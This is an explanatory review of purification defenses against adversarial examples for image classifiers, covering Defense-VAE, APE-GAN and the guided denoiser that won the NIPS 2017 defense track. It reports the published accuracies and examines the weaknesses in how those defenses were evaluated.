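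The C&W learning rates look odd because they are hundreds of times larger than the 0.01 that Carlini and Wagner (2017) used in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*. The learning rate sets how far the search moves the image at each step, and a search with steps this large probably misses the smallest perturbation by a wide margin. The images that Li and Ji label C&W may therefore be easier to purify than those from a careful C&W attack, or at least quite different from them.

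They tested three variants:

- Defense-VAE puts the purifier in front of the original classifier.
- Defense-VAE-REC retrains the classifier on the purifier's output.
- Defense-VAE-E2E trains the purifier and classifier together, with the classifier's cross-entropy loss added to the VAE loss.

The joint training can start from random weights or from the two trained networks. Li and Ji found the second slightly better and report only that one. Both later variants lose the advantage of leaving the classifier unchanged.

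The end-to-end variant's training objective also includes the classification task, which Gu and Rigazio thought was missing from their autoencoder's objective. However, Li and Ji do not describe computing new attacks against the combined model as it trained, a step that later made the difference in the experiments of Li, Tian and colleagues.

### Defense-VAE's accuracy and speed

The next table gives accuracies averaged over three attacks (FGSM and RAND+FGSM, both with a budget of 0.3, and C&W) and four classifiers (three on CIFAR-10). CelebA contains about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, which the classifiers sorted into men and women.

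| Dataset | Clean, no purifier | Attacked, no purifier | Defense-VAE | Retrained classifier | End to end | Defense-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.1% | 7.6% | 94.9% | 96.1% | 97.6% | 97.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 85.0% | 10.3% | 79.2% | 84.5% | 86.3% | 82.6% |
| CelebA | 95.2% | 5.3% | 91.6% | 93.8% | 94.4% | 87.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 78.6% | 5.4% | 44.3% | 48.8% | 50.4% | 41.0% |

Defense-VAE recovered most of the lost accuracy on every dataset except CIFAR-10. One possible reason for the exception is that its bottleneck removes detail needed to tell a cat from a dog in a 32-by-32 picture, whereas broad shapes are enough to tell men from women or one digit from another.

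The budget is another possible reason, because 0.3 is almost ten times the 8/255 that Kang and colleagues used on the same dataset. When Shen and colleagues used a budget of 0.3 on CIFAR-10, APE-GAN's accuracy on FGSM images was 44.1%, close to Defense-VAE's 45.5%. Li and Ji's results tables don't include clean images passed through the purifier, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

Retraining the classifier helped most on C&W images. On Fashion-MNIST, it raised the accuracy of a classifier without convolutional layers from 64.4% to 86.2%. Samangouei and colleagues had found that retraining made almost no difference to Defense-GAN. Li and Ji don't explain the contrast, but Defense-VAE's images may differ from real ones in a consistent way that the classifier can learn to allow for.

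On Fashion-MNIST, the end-to-end variant was more accurate on attacked images than the original classifiers were on clean ones. Most of this gain comes from one weak classifier, whose accuracy rose from 71.6% on clean images before joint training to 77.9% on FGSM images after it. Purifying the images can't have raised accuracy above the original 71.6%, so joint training must have improved the classifier itself.

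Li and Ji compared Defense-VAE mainly with Defense-GAN. To classify an image x, Defense-GAN searches for the generator input z whose output G(z) is closest to x, then gives G(z) to the classifier. The search takes L gradient steps from each of R random starting points. Li and Ji used the recommended settings, L = 200 and R = 10, for a total of 2,000 gradient steps per image. Defense-VAE needs one pass through the encoder and one through the decoder. For 1,000 Fashion-MNIST images, Defense-VAE took 9 seconds and Defense-GAN took 442. Doubling both L and R raised Defense-GAN's time to 1,720 seconds.

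The difference in speed between Defense-VAE and Defense-GAN is clearer than the difference in accuracy. Li and Ji write that Defense-VAE is more accurate, but with the original classifiers it was 2.5 points behind on MNIST and 3.3 behind on Fashion-MNIST. On digits attacked with C&W, its accuracy was 89.6%, against 96.9% for Defense-GAN. Only the end-to-end variant of Defense-VAE had a higher average accuracy than Defense-GAN on all four datasets, and its lead on MNIST was 0.2 points.

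On CIFAR-10, Defense-VAE's lead over Defense-GAN depends on the one classifier of the three that has no convolutional layers. On that classifier, Defense-VAE averaged 49.7% accuracy and Defense-GAN 27.0%. On the two convolutional classifiers, Defense-GAN averaged 48.0% and Defense-VAE 41.6%.

Defense-VAE did much better than Defense-GAN on transfer attacks. Li and Ji trained a substitute classifier on 150 test images, labelled by the classifier under attack, and used it to compute FGSM images. Defense-VAE averaged 97.6% accuracy on MNIST and 76.8% on Fashion-MNIST, against 91.7% and 49.1% for Defense-GAN. In their Fashion-MNIST examples, Defense-GAN often produced a different type of garment from the original. This is a plausible weakness of searching for the nearest generated image, because nothing in the search indicates which class an attacked image came from, whereas Defense-VAE learned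 that connection from its training pairs.

The same figures cast doubt on the Defense-GAN results that Li and Ji took as their baseline. On Fashion-MNIST, Defense-GAN's accuracy was 82.0% on FGSM images from an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier, and 49.1% on images from an attacker without it. The better-informed attacker could have used the other's images, so if the perturbation budgets were equal, the 82.0% reflects a weak attack more than a strong defense. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) later described an attack that bypassed Defense-GAN's search step and succeeded on 50% of MNIST digits.

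### Which model did the attacks target?

In both papers, the attacks labelled white-box appear to have targeted the bare classifier. Shen and colleagues list the classifier they used for each attack, and the generator appears in none of the attack formulas. They also report that L-BFGS images computed on a ResNet-18 caused only 10.7% errors on their CIFAR-10 DenseNet, compared with 9.9% on clean images, so the attacked images were specific to one classifier. Kang and colleagues read the paper the same way. They call an attack on the classifier alone the "conventional white-box setting" and test it separately from an attack on the purifier and classifier together.

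Li and Ji write that their setup for Defense-VAE closely follows Defense-GAN's. In the Defense-GAN paper, Samangouei and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one who knows both the classifier and the defense and can compute gradients on both. But Li and Ji describe only attacks on the target classifiers and never mention a gradient through the VAE. That gradient is easy to compute because the encoder, the random draw of z and the decoder are all differentiable.

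Their C&W results support this reading. Because the C&W attack has no fixed budget, an attacker who ran it properly through the whole defended model should succeed almost every time. Accuracies between 83% and 94% on C&W digits make sense if the images were made by attacking the classifier alone. The retrained and end-to-end variants face an even weaker test if, as the description suggests, the attacks still targeted the original classifier, because the defended model then contains a classifier the attacker never had access to.

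The comparison with Defense-GAN may therefore mix results from an attacker unaware of the defense with results from a better-informed one. Researchers have since attacked APE-GAN with knowledge of its generator. Carlini and Wagner computed their attack through Shen and colleagues' released code, and it succeeded on every image they tried. Kang and colleagues ran a 40-step PGD attack through the generator and classifier, which left 0.02% of CIFAR-10 images correctly classified.

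## Why does the guided denoiser compare network outputs instead of pixels?

APE-GAN and Defense-VAE learn mainly by comparing purified images with clean ones. Liao and colleagues first trained their denoiser the same way on ImageNet photographs. They found that a denoiser with a smaller pixel error could leave the classifier much less accurate than one with a larger error, so they trained the denoiser to reproduce the classifier's response to the clean image instead. A version of this denoiser won the defense track of the NIPS 2017 competition.

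### Two purifiers trained on pixel error

Liao and colleagues first trained two networks to minimize the sum of absolute pixel differences, ‖D(x′) − x‖₁. One was a convolutional version of Gu and Rigazio's autoencoder, whose narrow middle can lose fine detail in a photograph.

The other network was a U-Net, a design that comes from medical imaging. Like the autoencoder, it shrinks the image and then enlarges it again, but it has lateral connections between the two halves. The shrinking half has five blocks of convolutional layers, and each of the last four blocks cuts the image's height and width in half. The enlarging half has four blocks, each of which doubles the resolution, joins the result to the shrinking half's output at that resolution, and processes the two together. Fine detail can therefore reach the output without passing through the low-resolution middle of the network.

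The U-Net doesn't redraw the photograph. It estimates the perturbation, and the purifier subtracts that estimate, d(x′), from the attacked image:

D(x′) = x′ − d(x′)

The denoiser's team explains in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) that predicting only the noise is easier than rebuilding the whole image. A U-Net that always predicts zero noise returns the image unchanged, whereas an autoencoder first has to learn to copy it.

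The next table gives the average pixel error of each purifier's output and the accuracy of Inception v3 on it. The attacks are oblivious. Half of the images come from FGSM on Inception v3, and half from four-step iterated FGSM on Inception v3, Inception-ResNet v2 and a 50-layer ResNet together.

| Purifier | Pixel error, clean | Pixel error, 4/255 | Pixel error, 16/255 | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, 4/255 | Accuracy, 16/255 |
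|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.0177 | 0.0437 | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% |
| Autoencoder | 0.0360 | 0.0359 | 0.0360 | 58.3% | 51.4% | 36.7% |
| U-Net | 0.0150 | 0.0140 | 0.0164 | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% |

At an attack strength of 4/255, the U-Net has less than half the autoencoder's pixel error, yet the classifier gets 20.0% of the U-Net's images right, compared with 51.4% of the autoencoder's. At 16/255, the U-Net removes more than 60% of the pixel error that the attack caused, but accuracy is slightly lower than with no purifier.

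The autoencoder's pixel error is about 0.036 on both clean and attacked images, so it comes almost entirely from the autoencoder's blurring. For attacks of size 4/255, that is twice the error the attack had caused. But the blurring removes much of the perturbation along with the detail, so accuracy on these attacked images isn't far below the 58.3% on clean ones. The U-Net keeps the detail and, evidently, the harmful part of the perturbation. Its 20.0% accuracy is an average of 31.0% on the FGSM images and 8.9% on the iterated ones, according to the supplement by Liao and colleagues. Without a purifier, accuracy on those iterated images was 7.4%.

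### Error amplification

Liao and colleagues explained the mismatch by following the leftover perturbation through the classifier. For a changed image z and the clean image x, they computed the relative change at each layer l:

E_l = ‖f_l(z) − f_l(x)‖ / ‖f_l(x)‖

where f_l(x) is the list of outputs of layer l. A value of 0.1 means that the layer's outputs have moved by a tenth of their own size. They averaged E_l over 30 images that they had attacked with the iterated method at 16/255, and did the same for images with Gaussian noise and for the purified images.

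The U-Net's output differed much less from the clean image in its pixels than the attacked image did. But the difference grew from layer to layer in the classifier, and at the top it was close to that of the attacked image without denoising and far above that of random noise. Liao and colleagues call this the error amplification effect. They measured it on few images and with a single attack, but it accounts well for the accuracy, since the classifier's answer depends on the top layers.

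A leftover perturbation can be small and still do this because the classifier responds to its direction as well as its size. The single unit described earlier computes a weighted sum of the 268,203 values in a colour photograph, with every weight of size m. Random noise that moves each value up or down by 16/255 typically shifts the sum by about 32m, because most of the contributions cancel. A leftover of 1/255 per value has one-sixteenth of the noise's pixel error, but it shifts the sum by about 1,050m if it follows the signs of the weights.

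Shrinking an attack doesn't necessarily weaken it either. Reducing an FGSM perturbation at 16/255 to a quarter of its size gives the FGSM perturbation at 4/255, except at pixels that reach black or white. Without a purifier, Inception v3 classified 23.9% of the FGSM images correctly at 16/255 and 21.6% at 4/255. A purifier that removed three quarters of the perturbation from every pixel would therefore not have improved accuracy.

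The U-Net also removed only part of the perturbation. When Liao and colleagues plotted its estimate against the true perturbation, pixel by pixel, the fitted line had a slope below 1. Subtracting twice the estimate brought the slope close to 1. Accuracy rose from 20.0% to 40.7% at 4/255 and from 13.8% to 50.8% at 16/255, and fell from 75.3% to 73.7% on clean images. Removing too little was therefore a large part of the problem, but not all of it, since the guided denoiser reached 75.2% and 69.2% at those perturbation sizes.

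Later studies support the idea that a perturbation's direction matters. *Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems* (2019) compares FGSM perturbations with random ones of the same size in a residual network, a design whose layers each add a correction to their input. Both kinds mostly grew in the first two of the network's three stages, but the FGSM perturbations grew faster. In the third stage, the random perturbations shrank, while the FGSM ones grew sharply towards the end. At the final unit, the FGSM perturbation also lined up more closely than the random one with the direction that the unit stretches most.

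Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, examined the middle layers of a ResNet-50. In one example, the attacked network labelled a digital clock a space heater. These layers responded mainly to the relevant parts of the clean photograph, but also to irrelevant parts of the attacked one. They warn that this noise is hard to compare between networks, because changing the design or the training changes the scale of all the features. Liao and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by comparing different images in one fixed network.

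The growth may be less gradual than Liao and colleagues describe. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the change grew at each step between layers for 12 combinations of dataset and network, and set a limit for each step based on harmless changes to the images. On average, 87.5% of attacked images exceeded the limit at one or more steps, compared with 3.6% of harmlessly altered ones. The largest step accounted for about 70% of the total growth. Their measure differs from E_l, but it suggests that most of the amplification happens in a few layers.

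The type of layer may matter too. *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity* (2019) reports that VGG-16, an image classifier, amplifies the perturbation, and attributes this to the ReLU layers, which set negative values to zero. The convolutional layers between them reduced the amplification. A ReLU layer can't move two inputs further apart, so the perturbation presumably grows only relative to the clean signal, because the layer removes a larger share of the signal than of the perturbation.

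### Training the purifier on the classifier's response

If small pixel errors can grow into large errors at the top of the classifier, the purifier can learn from the errors at the top. Liao and colleagues kept the U-Net and replaced the pixel loss with

‖f_l(D(x′)) − f_l(x)‖₁

The defender computes the guided denoiser's loss by passing the clean image and the purified image through the same classifier and adding up the absolute differences between their outputs at layer l.

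If the purifier leaves a small error r = D(x′) − x in the image, the outputs of layer l change by roughly J_l r, where J_l is the Jacobian of layer l with respect to the image. The pixel loss is ‖r‖₁, and the guided loss is approximately ‖J_l r‖₁. The guided loss is therefore large for errors that the classifier amplifies and close to zero for errors that barely change the layer's outputs, however visible they are.

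The gradient of this loss passes back through the classifier to the purifier, but training changes only the purifier's weights. If the classifier could change too, the two networks could reduce the loss to zero by giving every image the same output. Freezing it also keeps the defender's existing classifier unchanged. However, the defender needs the weights of some suitable classifier during training, which the losses of APE-GAN and the original Defense-VAE don't require.

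Liao and colleagues trained three versions:

- The feature guided denoiser compares the outputs of the topmost convolutional layer, which the classifier averages over the image before its final decision.
- The logit guided denoiser compares the logits.
- The class label guided denoiser minimizes the classifier's ordinary classification loss on the purified image.

Only the class label guided denoiser needs correct labels, while the other two can train on just pairs of clean and attacked images because their target is the classifier's response to the clean image. They therefore learn to restore that response even when it is wrong. Liao and colleagues included both the feature and logits versions because the convolutional features carry more information, while the logits directly represent the classifier's answer.

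### Training data and accuracy

Liao and colleagues built the training set from 30,000 ImageNet photographs, 30 from each class. They attacked every photograph in seven ways, which gave 210,000 attacked images, and included no unattacked ones. Four attacks used FGSM against Inception v3, Inception-ResNet v2, the 50-layer ResNet, and all three together. The other three used iterated FGSM against the three networks together, with two, four and eight steps. For each image, they drew the perturbation budget at random from the whole numbers 1 to 16, out of 255.

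The tests used 10,000 photographs from ImageNet's validation set. The purifier had been trained on both attacks in the oblivious test, but not on these photographs. The transfer test used the same two attacks, with the images computed on Inception v4.

Liao and colleagues mainly compared their denoiser with ensemble adversarial training, which they considered the best existing defense for large images. That method trains a classifier on adversarial images, some of them generated using other networks.

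| Defense of Inception v3 | Clean | Oblivious, 4/255 | Oblivious, 16/255 | Transfer, 4/255 | Transfer, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% | 61.2% | 41.0% |
| Pixel guided denoiser (U-Net) | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% | 67.5% | 55.7% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 76.9% | 69.8% | 58.0% | 72.4% | 62.0% |
| Feature guided denoiser | 76.1% | 73.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
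| Logit guided denoiser | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% | 75.1% | 72.2% |
| Class label guided denoiser | 74.9% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 74.5% | 71.1% |

With the same U-Net and training images, changing the loss raised accuracy on the oblivious test at 4/255 from 20.0% to 75.2%, 1.5 points below the undefended classifier's accuracy on clean images. The differences among the guided versions were small. The class label guided denoiser did best on the oblivious test but lost the most accuracy on clean images, and at 4/255 it was more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. This may be because it never trained on a clean image. Liao and colleagues chose the logit guided version as their default because it balanced accuracy on attacked and clean images.

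The comparison with adversarial training is harder to interpret. The oblivious images targeted the ordinary Inception v3, so they tested only whether attacks transfer to the adversarially trained network, which has different weights. In the supplement, Liao and colleagues attacked the adversarially trained network directly, and its accuracy rose a little, to 71.4% at 4/255 and 61.7% at 16/255. A direct attack should lower accuracy at least as much as a transferred one, so these attacks were probably too weak to expose the network's real vulnerabilities. Adding a logit guided denoiser trained for that network raised accuracy on the new images to 75.0% and 72.5%, not much better than the same kind of denoiser achieved with the ordinary classifier.

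Liao and colleagues also tried attacks on five other networks at once. On FGSM images at 16/255, the logit guided denoiser reached 70.5% accuracy, against 50.2% for adversarial training. On eight-step iterated images at the same budget, the two were almost equal, at 59.4% and 59.3%. The researchers describe the result as a win by a large margin, but that is true only for the single-step attack.

Liao et al. attribute the small amount of training data to the task, arguing that learning to denoise is much easier than learning to classify and defend at once. That is plausible, but the guided loss also relies on what Inception v3 learned from 1.2 million images. Leaving this out of the comparison of training requirements is reasonable if the defender already has a classifier, but misleading otherwise.

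*Removing Adversarial Noise in Class Activation Feature Space* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2021) compared the guided denoiser with APE-GAN on photographs of house numbers. After a PGD attack on the classifier, the error rate was 93.2% behind APE-GAN and 57.4% behind the guided denoiser. After an attack that uses many shifted copies of the image, it was 89.5% behind APE-GAN and 90.8% behind the guided denoiser. The two purifiers differ in architecture as well as loss, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the guided loss. A separate experiment on CIFAR-10 images is more directly relevant to that loss. Across three attacks, the share of images that fooled the classifier rose with the distance between clean and attacked images in the classifier's last convolutional features, weighted by their importance to the predicted class. The feature guided denoiser learns to reduce distance in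 feature space.

### Other classifiers and unseen classes

A test with a ResNet suggests that the guided denoiser can protect classifiers other than the one whose responses it learned from. The ResNet's accuracy on attacked images was at most 1.9 points lower with the denoiser trained on Inception v3 than with a denoiser of its own, and that largest gap came on the transfer images at 16/255. On clean images, the Inception v3 denoiser lowered the ResNet's accuracy by 1.1 points, compared with 0.1 for the ResNet's own denoiser.

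Part of this test was also closer to an attack on the ResNet than its label suggests, because a 50-layer ResNet was one of the three networks used to generate the iterated images. At 16/255, those images reduced the undefended ResNet's accuracy to 25.3%, and the FGSM images from Inception v3 reduced it to 51.4%. The Inception-trained denoiser raised accuracy to 67.1% and 76.2%, respectively.

A denoiser guided by an adversarially trained network transferred less well to other classifiers. In the supplement, Liao and colleagues trained one denoiser with the ordinary Inception v3 and another with the adversarially trained version. Sending each denoiser's output only to its own classifier and averaging the logits gave 77.4% accuracy at 4/255, better than either pair alone. Sending both denoisers' outputs to both classifiers lowered accuracy to 69.9%. The drop probably came from the ordinary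 Inception v3 classifying images from the denoiser trained with the adversarially trained version. That version tolerates small leftover perturbations, so its denoiser may have left in some that the ordinary network amplifies.

Liao and colleagues also tested whether the denoiser works on kinds of objects it had not seen in training. They trained a logit guided denoiser on 750 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and tested it on the other 250.

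| Test on 250 classes missing from the denoiser's training | Clean | Oblivious, 4/255 | Oblivious, 16/255 | Transfer, 4/255 | Transfer, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No purifier | 76.6% | 15.4% | 15.3% | 61.5% | 41.7% |
| Logit guided denoiser | 76.3% | 73.9% | 65.7% | 74.8% | 72.2% |

Accuracy was close to that of the denoiser trained on every class, and the largest gap was 3.5 points, on the oblivious images at 16/255. The denoiser trained on only some classes had therefore learned something about perturbations that doesn't depend much on the subject of the picture. However, the classifier had trained on all 1,000 classes, so the experiment doesn't show how the defense would handle objects that neither network had trained on.

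### Why the purified image can be noisier than the attacked one

The guided denoiser's output was further from the clean photograph, in pixels, than the attacked image was. When Liao and colleagues magnified the purified images, they saw added noise. In the layer-by-layer comparison, the guided denoiser's curve started above the attacked image's and ended far below it, close to the curve for random noise. This is possible because the guided loss does not directly penalize pixel errors, so a purifier can change the picture a great deal without penalty if the classifier hardly responds to the change.

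The comparison between estimated and true perturbations gives more detail. For the logit guided denoiser, the fitted slope was greater than 1, and the individual estimates scattered widely around the line. Write the estimate as

d(x′) = k(x′ − x) + s

where k is the slope and s is the scatter. Subtracting it from the attacked image leaves an error of

D(x′) − x = (1 − k)(x′ − x) − s

When k is below 1, as it was for the pixel guided denoiser, part of the original attack remains. When k is above 1, the denoiser overcorrects, and the first term becomes a small perturbation in the opposite direction to the attack. The scatter accounts for much of the visible noise.

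Liao and colleagues conclude that the guided denoiser removes adversarial noise, as the strong correlation between the estimated and true perturbations indicates, and also adds a perturbation of its own that makes the image easier to classify. They call it an "anti-adversarial transformer". This could explain why the denoiser transfers to the ResNet, since adversarial perturbations often work on several networks and helpful ones might too. But they didn't test the added perturbation separately, for example by applying it to clean images or removing the part that opposes the attack, so its contribution to the result is unknown. A helpful perturbation also doesn't prevent an attacker from finding another harmful one. *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* did this with a white-box attack and a budget of only 4/255.

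A later experiment separated the two kinds of loss more cleanly, although it used random noise instead of attacks. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) trained denoisers to remove Gaussian noise so that a fixed classifier could label noisy copies of an image. They trained some denoisers on pixel error and others to make the classifier give a noisy image the label it had given the clean one, which needs no human labels. They compared the denoisers by certified accuracy, the share of images that the classifier labels correctly and whose label provably can't change within a given distance. On CIFAR-10, the denoisers trained on the classifier's labels had higher certified accuracy, and those trained first on pixel error and then on labels fell in between. Training on labels again left strange artifacts in the example images, while training on pixel error gave cleaner pictures.

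Training the denoiser on pixel error first helped when the defender couldn't see inside the classifier and had to train with substitutes. One substitute was then enough for the denoiser to work well with the real classifier. A denoiser trained only on labels needed more, and Salman and colleagues used 14. Without pixel error, a denoiser may fit the peculiarities of the classifier guiding it more closely. Pixel error and classifier-based losses are still used together. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) trains a small U-Net to remove Gaussian noise, and its loss is a weighted sum of pixel error and a term that rewards agreement between the classifier's features for the clean and denoised images.

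## What did winning the NIPS 2017 defense track establish?

In most of the tests described so far, the researchers who built a purifier also chose the attacks on it. In the NIPS 2017 competition, independent teams wrote the attacks and had an incentive to make them strong. The guided denoiser finished first among 107 defenses, with an average accuracy of 95.3%, but its accuracy against the most effective attack was 11.8%. In 2019, an attack computed on four ordinary public classifiers fooled the same denoiser on 82.6% of images.

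### How the competition worked

Google Brain ran the competition on Kaggle, a machine-learning contest website, with separate tracks for untargeted attacks, targeted attacks and defenses. Teams submitted programs, and the organizers ran every attack on the same images and then every defense on the attacked images. The final round, which closed on 1 October 2017, received 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defenses.

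Kurakin and colleagues wanted photographs that no team could have trained on, so they collected new ones similar to those in ImageNet, labelled them with a pretrained classifier and checked the labels by hand. They released 1,000 for development and kept another 5,000 secret for the final round.

The organizers divided the 5,000 images into batches of 100 and drew a perturbation budget for each batch at random from 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255. An attack program received the images and the budget, and in the targeted track also the wrong label to aim for. It did not receive the correct labels, so some teams used a public classifier's predictions instead. The organizers then clipped the attacked images to the budget. Every attack and defense program had 500 seconds per batch.

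A defense d earned a point for each attacked image it labelled correctly. Its score was

(1 / (|A|·N)) · Σₐ Σₖ [ d(a(Iₖ)) = yₖ ]

where A is the set of attacks, N is the number of images, a(Iₖ) is image k after attack a, and the bracket is 1 if the label is correct and 0 otherwise. The organizers left out attacks that crashed or ran out of time on any image. Dividing the published raw scores by the final ones gives 725,000 attacked images, which implies that 145 attacks counted.

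The attackers had to fool classifiers they had never seen and could not query. Most of the leading teams attacked several public pretrained ImageNet classifiers at once, hoping that an image that fooled all of them would also fool an unknown model. These were transfer attacks, but they came close to oblivious attacks when a defense was built on one of the same public classifiers, as the winning defense was.

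### The winning entry

Liao and colleagues entered as team TsAIL, from Tsinghua University. Their defense used four pretrained classifiers, each with its own feature guided denoiser. Two of the classifiers, an Inception v3 and an Inception-ResNet v2, had undergone ensemble adversarial training. The others were an ordinary 152-layer ResNet and a ResNeXt-101, a later variant of the ResNet. The defense passed an image through all four pairs, averaged the logits and chose the class with the highest average.

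For the competition, the team trained its denoisers on 20,000 ImageNet photographs instead of the 30,000 in its research paper, and on 14 kinds of attack instead of seven. Most of the 14 were iterative attacks on several models at once. All of them used a budget of 16/255, the largest in the competition, instead of a random one.

The table shows the four best defenses and the organizers' strongest baseline. A defense's worst-case score is its lowest accuracy against any single attack. The organizers computed this score afterwards, and it did not affect the ranking.

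| Rank | Team | Defense | Score | Worst-case score | Median time per 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TsAIL | Guided denoisers with four classifiers | 0.953 | 0.118 | 51 s |
| 2 | iyswim | Random resizing and padding, then one adversarially trained classifier | 0.924 | 0.252 | 126 s |
| 3 | Anil Thomas | JPEG compression, rotation, shifting and zooming | 0.915 | 0.267 | 97 s |
| 4 | erko | Median filter, then several adversarially trained classifiers | 0.912 | 0.292 | 87 s |
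| 56 | Baseline | Adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2 | 0.773 | 0.019 | 17 s |

Liao and colleagues describe their margin over the other teams as large. Their denoiser scored 0.9532 against the runner-up's 0.9235, a gap of three points that amounts to 39% fewer errors. It made about a fifth as many errors as the baseline. It was also the fastest of the leading entries, averaging 50 seconds per batch. The runner-up took 122 seconds because it classified 30 randomly resized and padded versions of each image and averaged the results.

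It is harder to say how much of this success came from the denoisers. The runner-up used the same classifier as the baseline, so random resizing, padding and averaging alone raised the score from 0.773 to 0.924. The fourth-placed defense had no trained purifier. It replaced each pixel with the median of a two-by-two window and finished four points behind the winner. The winning entry combined denoising with adversarial training and with averaging over four different networks, and the competition did not test these separately.

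The team also won both attack tracks. Its attack was iterated FGSM with momentum, which keeps a running total of past gradients so that one misleading gradient has less influence:

gₜ₊₁ = μ·gₜ + ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

With μ = 1 and ten steps against eight public classifiers, this attack had the highest average success rate in the final round, fooling the defenses 78.2% of the time. Its lowest rate was 13.6%, against a defense that was evidently the team's own denoiser, because a later paper quotes the same official figure for it. The denoisers had probably trained on fairly similar images, since most of their training attacks were also iterative and aimed at many models at once. The attack was therefore unusually easy for the winning defense.

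### What the score measures

The score is an average over all the submitted attacks, and many of them were weak. The organizers' best untargeted baseline was a single FGSM step, the simplest attack in common use. It would have placed 44th among the 91 untargeted submissions, so about half of them did worse. Another 65 submissions were targeted attacks, which Kurakin and colleagues call much weaker than untargeted ones. So a defense could do badly against the few best attacks and still have a very high average.

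One strong attack had little effect on the winning entry's average score. The denoiser's accuracy against its worst attack was 11.8%, which means it misclassified about 4,400 of the 5,000 images. Those mistakes made up 13% of its errors across all 145 attacks. Without that attack, its average score would have been 95.9% instead of 95.3%. Kurakin and colleagues don't identify the attack.

Other attacks also did real damage. The organizers published a worst-case score for each untargeted attack, meaning the share of images on which it fooled the defense that resisted it best. The second-placed attack, by Sangxia Huang of Sony Mobile, scored 34.1%, so every defense, including the denoiser, got at least about a third of its images wrong. Huang computed gradients on seven public classifiers and averaged them over slightly distorted copies of each image, to help the perturbation survive changes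 to the picture. The fifth-placed attack scored 33.2%.

The best worst-case score among all 107 defenses was 0.536, and the entry that achieved it ranked 24th by average score. If the organizers had ranked by worst-case score, the denoiser would have finished behind the three teams that placed just below it. Kurakin and colleagues take the gap between average and worst-case scores as a sign that a defense can achieve high average accuracy even though adversarial examples that fool it still exist.

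Even the worst-case score is optimistic. It uses one attack for all 5,000 images, while a real attacker could try several and keep whichever worked on each image:

Σₖ minₐ [ d(a(Iₖ)) = yₖ ] ≤ minₐ Σₖ [ d(a(Iₖ)) = yₖ ]

The left side counts the images on which no submitted attack succeeded. It can't be larger than the right side, which the organizers used to compute their score.

The score also shouldn't be compared with accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. In the team's experiments, Inception v3 classified only 76.7% of clean photographs correctly, so a score of 95.3% on attacked images means the competition's images must have been easier. The organizers' labelling method probably favoured pictures that classifiers already recognized.

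Finally, the competition didn't test attackers who can query the defense. Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, distinguish a "pure" black-box attacker, who trains a substitute classifier on the original data, from an adaptive one, who trains the substitute on labels obtained from the defended model. The adaptive attacker's substitute therefore imitates the defense as well as the classifier. They tried both attacks on nine later defenses, using small images, and found that seven improved security by less than 25% over an undefended network. The guided denoiser wasn't among the nine, but its competition score doesn't show how it would fare against an adaptive attacker.

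### The case for counting it as progress

The organizers argued that a competition simulates real security better than a test by the defense's inventors, because the attackers are independent and want to win. They did not claim that it could prove a defense secure. The denoiser withstood these attacks more often than any other entry. Kurakin and colleagues concluded that practical systems might reach a reasonable level of robustness if attackers have no access to the model.

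Uesato and colleagues list the guided denoiser and ensemble adversarial training as real progress against black-box attackers, and they credit the shared evaluation procedure for much of that progress. They also argue that much of the reported progress against white-box attackers was illusory, and their own white-box attack reduced the denoiser's accuracy to 0%. These findings are compatible because a defense can be useful when its weights stay secret and attackers can't experiment on it. The competition tested something close to that situation.

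The first follow-up supported this view. In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018) rebuilt the top three defenses and attacked them with a new method. The group included all five members of the runner-up team. Their method randomly resizes and pads the image before computing some of the gradients, so that the perturbation depends less on the network used to make it. They followed the competition's rules for the perturbation budget, drawing it from 4/255 to 16/255 for each batch, and computed the attacks on eight public classifiers together.

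| Attack on eight public classifiers | Winner (guided denoisers) | Second place | Third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated FGSM | 14.0% | 35.6% | 30.9% |
| With momentum | 14.9% | 45.7% | 46.6% |
| With random resizing | 22.7% | 58.4% | 48.0% |
| With both | 20.0% | 69.8% | 64.4% |

The figures are attack success rates, the share of images that the defense got wrong. The new method nearly doubled the success rate against the runner-up, whose defense uses the same kind of random resizing, but raised it by at most nine percentage points against the denoisers. The eight classifiers included both of the adversarially trained networks in the winning entry. One of them, the Inception-ResNet, misclassified 96.4% of the iterated FGSM images without a purifier. The full winning entry misclassified 14.0% of the same images. Some of that difference comes from the two classifiers in the entry that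 the attack hadn't targeted, but the denoisers probably contributed substantially too.

### Transfer attacks since 2018

The denoiser's advantage over other defenses lasted about eighteen months. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (Dong, Pang and colleagues, 2019) introduced a small change to existing attacks that made them transfer much better. Three of the four researchers, Yinpeng Dong, Tianyu Pang and Jun Zhu, had been on the team that built the denoiser.

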